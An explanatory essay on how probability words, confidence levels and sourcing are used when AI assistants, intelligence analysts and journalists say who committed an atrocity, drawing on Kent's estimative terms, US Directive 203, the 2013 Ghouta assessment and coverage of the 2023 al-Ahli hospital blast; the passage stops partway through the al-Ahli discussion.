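# Probability words in AI statements about who committed an atrocity

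## What exactly is being claimed when an AI says who committed an atrocity?

A responsibility claim is a statement that a particular person, armed force, group or state carried out or ordered an act. Journalists, governments and courts make such claims about atrocities. AI assistants now make them too, when users ask who shelled a market or emptied a village. These assistants are chatbots built on large language models, and they sometimes search the web before answering. In everyday use, an atrocity is the deliberate or unlawful killing or grave abuse of many people, whatever a court may later find. The evidence about who committed one may be overwhelming or may amount to a single blurred video, and the wording of the answer should show the reader how strong it is.

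Writers mostly express uncertainty with hedges, meaning any wording that signals less than full commitment to a claim, such as "reportedly" or "appears to have". Hedges that indicate how probable a claim is, such as "likely" or "almost certainly", are called estimative terms. Intelligence agencies, newsrooms and war-crimes investigators all have conventions for these words. But a sentence that names the perpetrator of an atrocity usually contains several claims, and the evidence is rarely equally good for all of them, so it matters which claim the hedge applies to.

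### The claims inside one sentence

Take "X massacred the villagers", where X is an army. Anyone who asserts this flatly takes on most or all of the following:

1. Villagers died by violence.
2. They died in a certain way, by gunfire at close range, say, and not in a fire or under stray shells.
3. Soldiers of X did the killing.
4. Commanders of X ordered it, or at least X as an organisation answers for it.
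5. The killers meant to kill, and knew that these were villagers.
6. The act has a legal name, such as "war crime". The verb "massacred" only hints at one, but many readers will supply it.
7. It was wrong.

The third and fourth claims are easy to confuse, because the name of an army or a country can stand for a soldier, a general or a government. Writers on hacking have had to distinguish them. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer from the computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. A man in Greece is controlling her computer. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group, whose boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service. The friend complained about the American facility, but neither man mentioned computers. "Who is responsible?" has three possible answers: a machine, the person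 at the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Which one the asker needs depends on what they plan to do with it, and identifying the party ultimately responsible involves legal and political questions as well as factual ones.

The same distinctions apply to a massacre or an air strike. Fragments in a crater can show what type of missile was used without showing which crew launched it, and knowing the crew does not establish who gave the order or what that person knew. A user who asks "who did it?" may want to know any of these things, and an assistant that answers with the name of a country has chosen one without telling the user.

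The culprit may also be missing from everyone's list of suspects. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) treats "who committed a particular crime" as a fact with several possible values, which may have to include "none of the above". Even in a war between two armies, the cause may be a militia, a band of deserters or an accident, but readers tend to take "probably not X" to mean "so it was Y".

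### Where the hedge falls

The seventh claim depends on only some of the others. Suppose investigators find forty villagers shot at close range with their hands tied, and nobody yet knows who shot them. The scene makes clear how the villagers died, that the killing was intentional, and that it was wrong, whoever did it. Lin similarly points out that investigators can often infer bad intent from what happened to a computer system before they have identified any actor. An assistant can therefore condemn such a killing without reservation while leaving open who did it.

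An AI cannot always condemn an attack with confidence while leaving open who carried it out. If a school blows up and the cause may have been a misfire, the deaths are a calamity either way, but whether someone committed a crime depends on what the people who fired knew and intended. The moral judgement doesn't depend on the perpetrator's name, but it is only as firm as the claims it does depend on, such as those about intent.

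In "X allegedly massacred the villagers", the adverb covers the whole sentence, so a reader could think that the deaths themselves are in doubt. The Associated Press stylebook, as quoted in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, warns against a similar mistake, using "alleged" for an event "known to have occurred, when the dispute is over who participated in it". For example, "He attended the alleged meeting" is wrong if the meeting certainly took place and only his presence is in question. If it is unclear whether a crime happened at all, the hedge does belong on the event, and the *Review* accepts "alleged theft" in that case.

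A misplaced hedge can also cast doubt on the wrong person. A reader wrote to Poynter (2003), an American journalism institute, to complain that reporters were calling a woman who had accused a basketball star of rape an "alleged" victim. She thought they would never use the word for a woman attacked the same night by a stranger. The institute's columnist replied that "alleged" is meant to protect the presumption of innocence, not to cast doubt on the person who reports the crime, and that reporters should write "the accuser" instead. The parallel with a massacre is imperfect, since in a rape case the dispute may be over whether there was a crime. Still, when the suspect in an atrocity is well known, doubt that should apply only to the suspect could easily spread to the victims in the same way.

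Splitting the sentence mostly removes the confusion about which claim is uncertain. For example, an AI could write, "Gunmen killed forty villagers, who were found with their hands tied. It was an atrocity. Survivors say the gunmen belonged to X, and nobody has confirmed that independently." The doubt now applies only to which group the gunmen belonged to, and the reader learns that this claim comes from survivors.

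### How the uncertainty compounds

Splitting the sentence also exposes a problem of arithmetic. Here is an invented case. An explosion destroys a clinic. An analyst is 95% sure that a missile caused it. If it was a missile, the analyst is 80% sure that side A fired it. If side A fired it, the analyst thinks it 60% likely that A's commanders knew the target was civilian. Every step looks probable. To find the chance that they all hold, one multiplies, and the possibilities divide up like this:

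| What happened | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than a missile caused the blast | 1 − 0.95 | 5% |
| A missile, but A did not fire it | 0.95 × 0.20 | 19% |
| A's missile, and the commanders did not know | 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 | about 30% |
| A's missile, and the commanders knew | 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 | about 46% |

So "A fired a missile at the clinic" has a probability of 76%, and "A knowingly fired a missile at a clinic" has a probability slightly below 50%. (The probability that A caused the blast by any means could be a little above 76%, because the 5% in the first row might include a bomb that A planted.) "A probably did it" is a fair summary of the first claim but not of the second, and many readers will take it to mean the second.

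People tend to average the probabilities of the steps in a chain instead of multiplying them. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Heuer's (1999) book for intelligence analysts, gives the example of three events that are each 70% likely. The chance that all three happened is just over 34%, and adding a fourth such event lowers it to 24%, but averaging leaves it at 70%. In the clinic case, the three steps average about 78%, but the chance that all of them are true is 46%. The whole chain can't be more probable than its least probable step. Averaging also makes a story seem more likely when plausible details are added, although each detail makes it less likely. An account that supplies the unit, the order and the motive will convince more people than a bare one, even though more of it could be false.

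Multiplying probabilities can also mislead, and legal scholars have argued about this for decades. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, discuss a plaintiff who proves each of three elements of a negligence claim to a probability of 0.6 and so seems to have proved the whole claim to only 0.216. They think commentators have exaggerated the difficulty, because the facts of a single case usually depend on one another, and the simple product is correct only for independent facts. Suppose two claims each have a probability of 0.6 taken alone, but the second rises to 0.9 if the first is true. The chance of both is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, rather than 0.36. The "if" clauses in the clinic example account for this kind of dependence. The 80% is the chance that A fired *given* that it was a missile, and if only A owned missiles of that type, the figure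 would be close to 100%. An assistant that estimated the probability of each claim on its own and multiplied the results could easily end up too doubtful.

### Likelihood, confidence level and calibration

A 46% chance that the commanders knew describes the state of the speaker's knowledge, since the commanders either knew or did not. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has been flipped and covered before anyone looks. The coin already shows heads or tails, but the right probability to state is still one half. Uncertainty about the future often includes real randomness, whereas uncertainty about the past is generally a lack of knowledge, which better evidence could in principle remove. An assistant's probability likewise depends on the evidence it has, and one good web search can change it although nothing about the event has changed.

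*Likelihood* is how probable it is that the claim is true, which is easy to confuse with how reliable a witness is. Heuer illustrates the difference with a fighter that attacks an American reconnaissance flight at dusk during the Vietnam War. The pilot identifies the fighter as Cambodian, and tests show that he identifies such planes correctly 80% of the time. But 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 such encounters, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian. Only 12 of his 29 "Cambodian" sightings would be right, so the likelihood that the attacker was Cambodian is about 41%, even though the witness is 80% reliable. This calculation assumes that both countries' planes were equally likely to attack, which would be the first thing to question in a real war. Background rates are necessary, but they can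 also let prejudice about "the kind of thing they do" into an estimate.

A *confidence level* rates how sound the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, usually as low, moderate or high. If you toss your own coin, you can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. If the coin came from a stranger you suspect is a trickster, you might still say 50%, because you don't know which way he may have rigged it, but your confidence would be low. Van der Bles and colleagues call uncertainty about the fact itself direct, and uncertainty about the quality of the evidence indirect. In a courtroom, the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty, while doubts about the forensic expert's competence are indirect.

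Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, give confidence a more practical meaning: how far the estimate might move if new information came in. On this reading, a low-confidence 80% means that tomorrow's satellite pictures may change the estimate to 30%, which is useful to know when asking about a bombing on the day it happens. In practice, people confuse confidence with likelihood. The US director of national intelligence spoke of "percentages of confidence" when he meant likelihood, and Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, note that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define "confidence" at all.

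*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. If an assistant rates a hundred responsibility claims at 70% and about seventy turn out to be true, it is well calibrated at that level; if only fifty do, it is overconfident. A single answer can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated, since a claim may be false even if 70% was the right estimate. People are generally poorly calibrated. Heuer reports that when participants in experiments give ranges that should contain the true figure 75% of the time, the figure falls outside them far more than 25% of the time. Good calibration alone doesn't make an assistant useful. If half of all accusations were true, an assistant that answered "50%" to every one would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which were true.

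### Accusing the innocent and doubting the guilty

An assistant can err by stating or implying that an innocent person committed an atrocity, or by casting doubt on the guilt of someone who committed one.

The first error, a false accusation, most directly harms the accused. This may be a soldier, a unit, or a whole people whose army or government is blamed, and who may suffer reprisals. It also harms the victims, because the real killers are no longer under suspicion. False accusations about matters other than massacres can do similar harm. Van der Bles and colleagues cite the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons, which described weapons programmes that did not exist. An official review later found that the dossier had dropped or obscured warnings about uncertainty in the original intelligence, and many people thought this had helped clear the way for war.

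Expressing too much doubt about who committed an atrocity harms survivors and the bereaved, who hear that what they saw is a matter of opinion. It also harms people the same force might attack next, because doubt about who is responsible makes punishment harder and weakens deterrence. The perpetrator benefits, since he may not need to persuade anyone of his innocence if he can make the question look open.

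Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a probability estimate should follow the evidence and should not be shifted to avoid whichever error seems worse. Caution, in their view, belongs in the decision about what to do. Their example is the American debate in spring 2011 over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. President Obama heard estimates that included 40, 60, 80 and 95%. Those four figures average 69%, but he concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that caution may have lowered his estimate, and so may a common habit of retreating to fifty-fifty when a question is complicated. Reporters make the same retreat when they write that "both sides blame each other", which is a mistake whenever the evidence favours one side.

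That separation is clearer for an analyst briefing a president than for an assistant answering the public. Naming a suspect to millions of readers affects the suspect, so the assistant has to decide whether to name him as well as estimate how likely it is that he was responsible. It might reasonably decline to name a private individual if it puts that probability at 60%. If it does name him, it should not understate or overstate the evidence.

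A hedge over the whole sentence can commit both errors at once. "X allegedly massacred the villagers" publicises an accusation against X that may rest on thin evidence, and it also makes well-documented deaths sound like a rumour. Several professions have developed vocabularies to avoid such errors. Intelligence agencies tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, courts and inquiries set a standard of proof that a finding must meet, and newsrooms attribute claims to their sources. Do any of these methods, alone or together, let an assistant avoid accusing the innocent without casting doubt on the guilt of actual perpetrators?

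## What do US intelligence standards require of "likely" and "high confidence"?

The American rules for words such as "likely" go back to 1964, when a senior CIA analyst, Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, asked his colleagues to use them consistently. He starts with an officer who makes three statements when reporting on a reconnaissance flight. The first is that there is a new airfield at a certain spot, with a runway 10,000 feet long. The second is that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. The third is that its owners could easily lengthen the runway and make the field a strategic base, and "sooner or later they probably will". The officer can state the first as fact because the camera recorded the airfield. He infers that it is military from the parked aircraft and the look of the support area, and Kent thought this evidence made it about 90% certain. Perhaps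 nobody knows whether the owners will lengthen the runway, because they may not have decided.

A claim about who committed an atrocity is like the claim that the airfield is military, because somebody knows the true answer but the speaker has to infer it. The deaths themselves are usually more like the airfield in the photograph, which can be observed directly.

### Kent's odds

Kent had worried about such words since 1951. That March a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the agencies for senior policymakers, described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%, which surprised the chairman, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the board members who had worked on the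 estimate with him. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

He and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, drew up a table of odds. They first took eleven phrases and gave each a number, but this drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and kept five. "Almost certain" meant 93% (give or take about 6 points), "probable" 75% (±12), "chances about even" 50% (±10), "probably not" 30% (±10) and "almost certainly not" 7% (±5).

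Kent gave "possible" no number. He wanted to reserve it for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and to use it without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". He pointed out that in a race with ten horses, it is possible for any horse to win, however poor its chances. "It is possible that the rebels staged the attack" is likewise true of nearly every attack in a civil war, but a reader may still think that someone has evidence for it.

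Kent also criticized words that let a writer avoid committing to a judgement. "Reportedly" by itself doesn't evaluate a report, and the reports that reach an intelligence agency range from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense. "Apparently" and "seems" leave it unclear to whom something appears so, and why. Even the careful phrase "we believe it is likely" can mislead. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a literal reader would multiply them and get 56%, although the writer only wanted to sound modest. Kent ruled that "likely" gives the odds and "we believe" adds nothing.

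Many of Kent's colleagues disliked the idea of an agreed vocabulary. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer on uncertain human affairs could convey only a general impression, and one of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Others laughed, or never bothered to learn what the table was. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging people one at a time. He admitted that he couldn't answer one of the poets' arguments, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer has chosen it. Experiments have since shown that this worry was well founded.

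*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a trial of numerical probabilities at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, in January 1976. Analysts added a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of those liked the percentages, but they had "little enthusiasm" for the letters, so the agency dropped the letters and kept the percentages for at least another year. Because five in six readers didn't reply, the survey is weak evidence that readers in general wanted numbers. Still, it is an early sign that people find a probability easier to use than a separate grade for the evidence behind it.

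### Iraq and Directive 203

US intelligence analysts mostly chose estimative words by habit until the agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. Their October 2002 estimate of those programmes attached confidence levels to its judgements without explaining what the levels meant. After the 2003 invasion, a search for the weapons found none. The two failures led Congress to reform the agencies in 2004. This account comes from researchers at the National Intelligence University, which belongs to the intelligence agencies, in a paper released in 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

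The reform law requires regular reviews of finished intelligence reports. Reviewers must ask, among other things, whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence", as the US Code text in PolicyRisk's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity* puts it. ODNI, which oversees the agencies, turned that phrase into a rulebook, Intelligence Community Directive 203, in 2007 and replaced it with a fuller version in January 2015. Analysts who want to express a probability in words must now take them from one of two sets in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015):

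| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms. If they do, they must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing, because a reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next will look for a difference.

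The scale runs from 1% to 99%, so a writer who uses any of its terms is claiming at least a 1% chance of being wrong. A settled fact should be stated without one. "Nazi Germany almost certainly murdered millions of Jews" would badly misstate the evidence, even though "almost certainly" is the strongest term on the scale. An AI assistant that added a probability term to every claim about responsibility, on the theory that hedging is always safer, would make this mistake with every well-documented atrocity.

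An analyst's confidence in a judgement may rest on the logic behind it, the quantity and quality of the source material, and how well the analyst understands the topic. ODNI forbids reports from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood, such as "likely". "We have high confidence that X likely shelled the market" breaks this rule, and readers may remember only one of the two terms. The report can use two sentences instead: "X likely shelled the market. We have high confidence in this judgement, because three independent kinds of evidence support it."

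The directive also covers what should accompany a probability word, and most of this would suit an accusation. Analysts should describe their sources, including what access a source had, what might bias it and whether someone may be trying to deceive them. They should distinguish evidence from assumptions, and when an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should weigh plausible alternative explanations. When a judgement changes, they should explain what new information or reasoning led to the change. They should also "not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An assistant that declines to say anything about responsibility until a court has ruled would fail this last requirement.

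ODNI has amended the directive twice since 2015, but the table is the same as in the original text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. One amendment changed the role of the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. The other requires annual training in the standards, in line with a law that Congress passed in December 2022 and revised in December 2025. The directive's future is not certain, because ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list that still includes it, carries a notice that all such policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction". Agencies are still using it for now. According to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*, in recent guidance the Defense Intelligence Agency still tells analysts to follow the directive.

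### What does a confidence level measure?

The directive assigns "likely" a range of probability but gives no comparable definition of low, moderate or high confidence. In the paper that ODNI released, the university's researchers conclude that the 2007 version "did not define confidence levels" and that agencies defined them differently. Most used the same three levels, and all gave most weight to source quality. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Two agencies with the same evidence about a massacre could therefore report different levels of confidence even if they agreed on what happened.

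In 2013, after complaints from senior readers, a deputy director of national intelligence ordered that some of the most important reports give probability and confidence in separate statements. The 2015 revision of the directive adopted the idea and was supposed to end the confusion. According to the researchers, whose information runs to April 2019, the confusion continued. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. The researchers set out four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or leave things alone.

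Confidence and likelihood aren't fully independent. The paper illustrates this with two forecasts about imaginary countries. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes sense with moderate confidence, but the researchers consider "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" nonsense with low confidence.

Arithmetic supports them if confidence means, as Friedman and Zeckhauser read it, how far an estimate might move when new evidence arrives. Today's probability has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, because otherwise the analyst should already have changed it. Suppose an analyst is 97% sure that an army carried out a massacre. The chance that tomorrow's evidence will lower the figure to 30% can be at most about 4%, even if every other outcome raises it to 100% (0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 100% is about 97%). For an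 analyst who is only 60% sure, the chance of a fall to 30% could be as high as 57%. So "almost certainly, but with low confidence" is close to a contradiction. "Likely, but with low confidence" is useful information, and is probably what an honest assistant should say on the first day after many attacks.

### The bands applied to an accusation

If a well-calibrated speaker uses the American table, between 20 and 45 of every hundred claims that "X likely did it" will be false, depending on where in the band they fall. For "very likely" the figure is 5 to 20, and for "almost certainly" it is 1 to 5. Forty-five wrong accusations in a hundred would be a scandal at most newspapers, but an intelligence analyst working at the bottom of the "likely" band could produce that many without doing anything wrong. The analyst's readers have the table or can get it, while someone asking an AI assistant about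 a bombed hospital normally doesn't have it.

The band for "likely" is also wide, running from 55%, barely better than a coin toss, to 80%, or four to one. A person might well repeat an accusation at 80% but keep quiet at 55%, and "likely" covers both. An assistant with a reason for a narrower figure could give one, such as "about 75%", although a number may also suggest more precision than the evidence supports, which was Kent's objection to his own first table.

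In the invented clinic case, it is "likely" (76%) that side A fired the missile, and there is a "roughly even chance" (46%) that it did so knowingly.

The table also gives odd results when there are more than two suspects. If the evidence points to an army with a probability of 40%, a militia with 35% and a foreign air force with 25%, all three fall between 20 and 45%, so it is correct to say of each that it is "unlikely" to have done it. But a reader who saw only the statement about the army would think it had been cleared, when it is the leading suspect. Kent had noticed the same problem with calling a 30% chance "improbable", which sounds like a dismissal even though such a chance can matter a great deal. His remedy was to use a few more words, which here might be "The army is the leading suspect, but it is more likely than not that someone else did it."

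British intelligence analysts use a similar scale, the probability yardstick. Its terms run from "remote chance" (up to 5%) through "highly unlikely" (10–20%), "unlikely" (25–35%), "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%) and "likely" or "probable" (55–75%) to "highly likely" (80–90%) and "almost certain" (95% and above). The British bands, unlike the American ones, have gaps between them, so a small change in an estimate is less likely to change the word. The two scales mostly agree on "likely". But "realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to abolish, and an American official reading it without the yardstick would have to guess what it meant, much as the State Department did in 1951. An AI assistant trained on both countries' documents has no single official set of meanings to rely on.

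### The Ghouta assessment

In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets carrying a nerve agent struck Ghouta, a belt of suburbs around Damascus where rebels were fighting the Syrian government. Nine days later, while President Obama was considering military action, the US government published its judgement of who was responsible. TIME reported Secretary of State John Kerry as saying that the agencies had reviewed the intelligence "more than mindful of the Iraq experience". It would be unfair to mark the text against the 2015 table, which didn't exist yet, but it is a rare public example of an intelligence judgement about an atrocity, and it uses different wording for different claims.

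The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013) contains at least these:

| Claim | How the assessment words it | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack took place | "A large body of independent sources indicates" it | Videos, medical staff, witnesses, thousands of social media posts |
| The weapon was a nerve agent | "We further assess" it, with no confidence level | About 3,600 patients at three hospitals, with matching symptoms |
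| The Syrian government did it | "High confidence" | Preparations beforehand; rocket launches from government-held ground |
| The opposition did it | "Highly unlikely" | No sign of such plans, or of any earlier attack on this scale |
| Officials knew of the attack and directed it | A "body of information" leads to this conclusion | An intercepted conversation, past practice |
| President Assad ordered it | Not claimed | He is the "ultimate decision maker" for the weapons programme |

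Some of the evidence is strong and specific. Satellites detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first report of a chemical attack appeared on social media. Other evidence is carefully qualified. The bodies in the videos had signs "consistent with, but not unique to" nerve agent exposure, so other causes were possible. In the intercepted conversation, a senior official confirmed that the government had used chemical weapons and worried that UN inspectors would find evidence. This implicates the government, but it doesn't show that the official or anyone above him gave the order.

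The main judgement has no likelihood term. The White House explained "high confidence" as the strongest position the agencies can take "short of confirmation". This ranks high confidence just below "confirmed" on a scale of certainty, and many readers would take that to mean something like 99%. Under Directive 203, a separate sentence would have to give the probability.

The closest the text comes to giving a probability is calling it "highly unlikely" that the opposition carried out the attack. That phrase isn't in the 2015 table, but the closest terms, "very unlikely" and "highly improbable", cover 5 to 20%. If the government and the opposition were the only possible culprits, the probability that the government did it would be 80 to 95%. That is a wide range for a document meant to help decide whether to bomb a country. The analysts may well have put the probability near the top of that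 range, but the published wording doesn't show whether they did.

In The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Syria* (2013), a reporter asked whether a rogue unit of the Syrian army could have carried out the attack. An official answered that the people who prepared it ran Assad's chemical programme, under a chain of command leading up to him, and that analysts had tested "all other explanations and scenarios". He didn't list the scenarios or say how probable any of them was. Another reporter asked for solid evidence that Assad had directly ordered the attack. The official replied that the agencies assessed Assad to be the decision-maker, but declined to give details. A colleague added that the United States had long made clear that Assad would be responsible for any use of chemical weapons by his regime, and that there could be "no doubt about that".

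The colleague's answer shifts from whether Assad gave the order to whether he is responsible for what his forces do. The written assessment can be criticised on a related point because it states flatly that Assad is the "ultimate decision maker", whereas the official on the call said the agencies "assess" this. The step from "his chemical troops did it" to "he was behind it" depends on that judgement, and Directive 203 would require it to be marked as a judgement.

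The day after publication, Reuters (2013) noted that the report offered no clear evidence that Assad had personally ordered the attack, and no physiological evidence of what had killed the victims. The officials had conceded the second point in their briefing, explaining that blood and tissue samples would take longer. Others questioned what the intercepted conversation meant. In December 2013 the journalist Seymour Hersh, relying largely on unnamed officials, argued in the *London Review of Books* that the administration had presented assumptions as facts and left out intelligence that a jihadist group could make sarin. A month later Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, calculated that the rockets could fly only about two kilometres, not far enough to have come from the launch areas on the White House map. If they were right, part of the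 published evidence was wrong, but government troops could still have fired the rockets from closer in.

Much of the uncertainty about the weapon itself soon went away. In a September 2013 report, Human Rights Watch still hedged each claim separately, saying that the attacks were "likely" chemical, one type of rocket was "likely" Syrian-made, and the agent was "most likely" sarin. On 16 September, the United Nations (2013) released the report of its inspectors, who had tested samples from the site. Legal Insurrection's *U.N. Chemical Weapons Report on Syria Released* (2013) reproduces their conclusion that there was "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets containing sarin. Russia called the report "one-sided", and a UN spokesman called its findings "indisputable", according to The Moscow Times' *UN Says Chemical Arms Report on Syria Attack 'Indisputable'* (2013).

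The inspectors had no power to say who was responsible. Yet RFE/RL reported that Britain, France and the United States all said the inspectors' report left "no doubt" that Assad's government was responsible. The White House argued that only the government had access to rockets of that kind. This is an inference, perhaps a good one, made by the governments rather than the inspectors. An assistant that wrote "the UN found that Assad's forces used sarin in Ghouta" based on that report would be attributing the governments' inference to the UN.

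In February 2014, a separate UN commission, which the Human Rights Council had set up to investigate crimes in Syria, concluded that the perpetrators likely had access to the Syrian military's chemical weapons stockpile and the expertise to handle large amounts of the agent safely. This supports the American judgement of August 2013 but does not repeat it, because "likely" applies to access to the stockpile and the commission did not name the perpetrators in that sentence. In November 2023, French magistrates issued a warrant for Assad's arrest over the attack. France's highest court annulled the warrant in July 2025 because he was a sitting head of state when it was issued, which has no bearing on whether he ordered the attack.

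## How do journalists and war-crimes investigators say who did it?

In most news reports about an atrocity, journalists give no probability but tell the reader who made the claim. This is best called sourcing, because the journalists' own word for it, "attribution", also means assigning responsibility. War-crimes investigators decide in advance how strong the evidence must be, then announce whether it meets that standard. Neither method gives a range of probability like the one Directive 203 attaches to "likely".

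### When a claim needs a source

The Associated Press has the plainest rule. It tells its reporters, in *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, to give a source for any disputable fact they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. In 2018 the BBC described a similar policy for claims and allegations it can't corroborate, and promised to avoid "unfounded speculation". It has since rewritten its guidelines, and the new edition, in force since September 2025, places impartiality ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

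On the day of an attack, who did it is nearly always disputable, and reporters have rarely seen the culprit, so a claim about who was responsible at first needs a source. An outlet can name the culprit in its own voice once its staff have seen the act or established the facts themselves. Reuters, in its *Standards & Values*, calls its own journalist or camera generally the best source on an event they witnessed. A reporter who watches soldiers fire into a crowd can write "soldiers fired into the crowd", while one who arrives an hour later can describe the bodies but needs a source to say who fired.

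None of these rules sets how much evidence counts as confirmation. Reuters forbids its journalists to portray allegations as fact. It also tells them that "the perpetrator of an atrocity" may deserve less space than the victims, but someone must decide who the perpetrator is before journalists can apply that rule. In practice editors decide, and two careful editors could disagree about the same evidence.

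A writer's choice of verb can also signal belief or doubt. "Said" records that someone made a statement and is neutral about whether it is true. "Claimed" suggests that the writer doubts it. "Alleged" marks an unproven accusation of wrongdoing, so it fits an army's statement that militants fired a rocket, but not the army's statement that it is itself innocent. Reuters warns its staff that "insists" might suggest taking sides, and that "rebut" and "refute" can imply an editorial judgement. The risk of appearing to take sides is greatest when a writer uses different verbs for two opponents. For example, "Israel said" followed by "Hamas claimed" suggests, without evidence, that readers should believe Israel over Hamas.

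Kent's complaint about "reportedly" has a counterpart in newsrooms. An older BBC guide allowed online journalists to use a single source for breaking news if they clearly named the source and said the news was unconfirmed. Under the guide, a word like "reportedly" was not enough.

Much of what the public learns about responsibility for an attack comes from officials who won't be named. Reuters tells its journalists to weigh such a source's track record, position and motive, to describe the source as fully as they can, and never to write "sources" when there is only one. It publishes a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and only with special authorisation. AP (2024) requires anonymous material to be factual and unobtainable any other way, and applies the same test to anonymous material in other outlets' reports.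 At the BBC, a serious anonymous allegation goes to the director of editorial policy, and the broadcast must make clear that the source, not the BBC, is making the allegation, according to The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*.

News reports usually give an anonymous source's job description and the reason for the anonymity. For example, a Reuters report in Dawn, *US has high confidence Palestinian rocket caused Gaza hospital blast*, relies on "a US official" who would not be named because the information was still confidential. This identifies the official's government but not the agency, or whether the official had read the underlying intelligence or only a summary.

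Even accurate attribution doesn't tell readers how probable a claim is. "The health ministry said an Israeli air strike hit the hospital" is true if the ministry said so, whether it knew, guessed or lied. Readers have to judge the probability from how much they trust the ministry, so two readers with opposite loyalties can understand the sentence correctly and still reach opposite beliefs. The outlet also influences their judgment by choosing which claim to put in the headline.

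### Al-Ahli: the first evening

At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion hit the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where many civilians had gone to escape Israeli strikes. Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas government, blamed an Israeli air strike and said it had killed 500 people, a figure the ministry soon lowered to 471. The Israeli military blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas. The group denied responsibility.

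Shortly after the news broke, the headline at the top of the New York Times website was "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says", according to Poynter (2023). Michigan Public's *News outlets backtrack on Gaza blast after relying on Hamas* (2023), a piece by NPR's media correspondent, gives the original headline as "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians say". Both versions attribute the claim to Palestinians. Reuters also called the blast an "Israeli air strike", citing Gaza officials, and AP's headline cited the "Health Ministry".

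So the Times had followed the basic rule, as its editors pointed out in a note six days later. In the part of the note reproduced in TheWrap's *New York Times Gaza hospital coverage missteps editor’s note*, the editors wrote that the first accounts had attributed the claim to Palestinian officials and mentioned that the Israeli military was investigating. They nevertheless concluded that the coverage had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. Although the coverage was properly sourced, the editors found that it had given readers the wrong impression of "what was known and how credible the account was", which is an error about probability.

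The headline's word order explains some of it. The accusation comes first, as a plain statement of fact, and the source comes last, where a hurried reader may miss it. The headline also attributes several claims of different quality to one source. A health ministry is better placed to count bodies than to identify a munition, though in this case others disputed the count as well. NPR's correspondent added that "Health Ministry" is an incomplete description of a source that belongs to one of the warring parties.

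The Times then changed the headline to "Israel and Palestinians Blame Each Other for Blast at Gaza Hospital That Killed Hundreds". This was accurate, and on the first evening it may have been the best anyone could do. But it would still have been accurate a week later, when the evidence had begun to favour one account.

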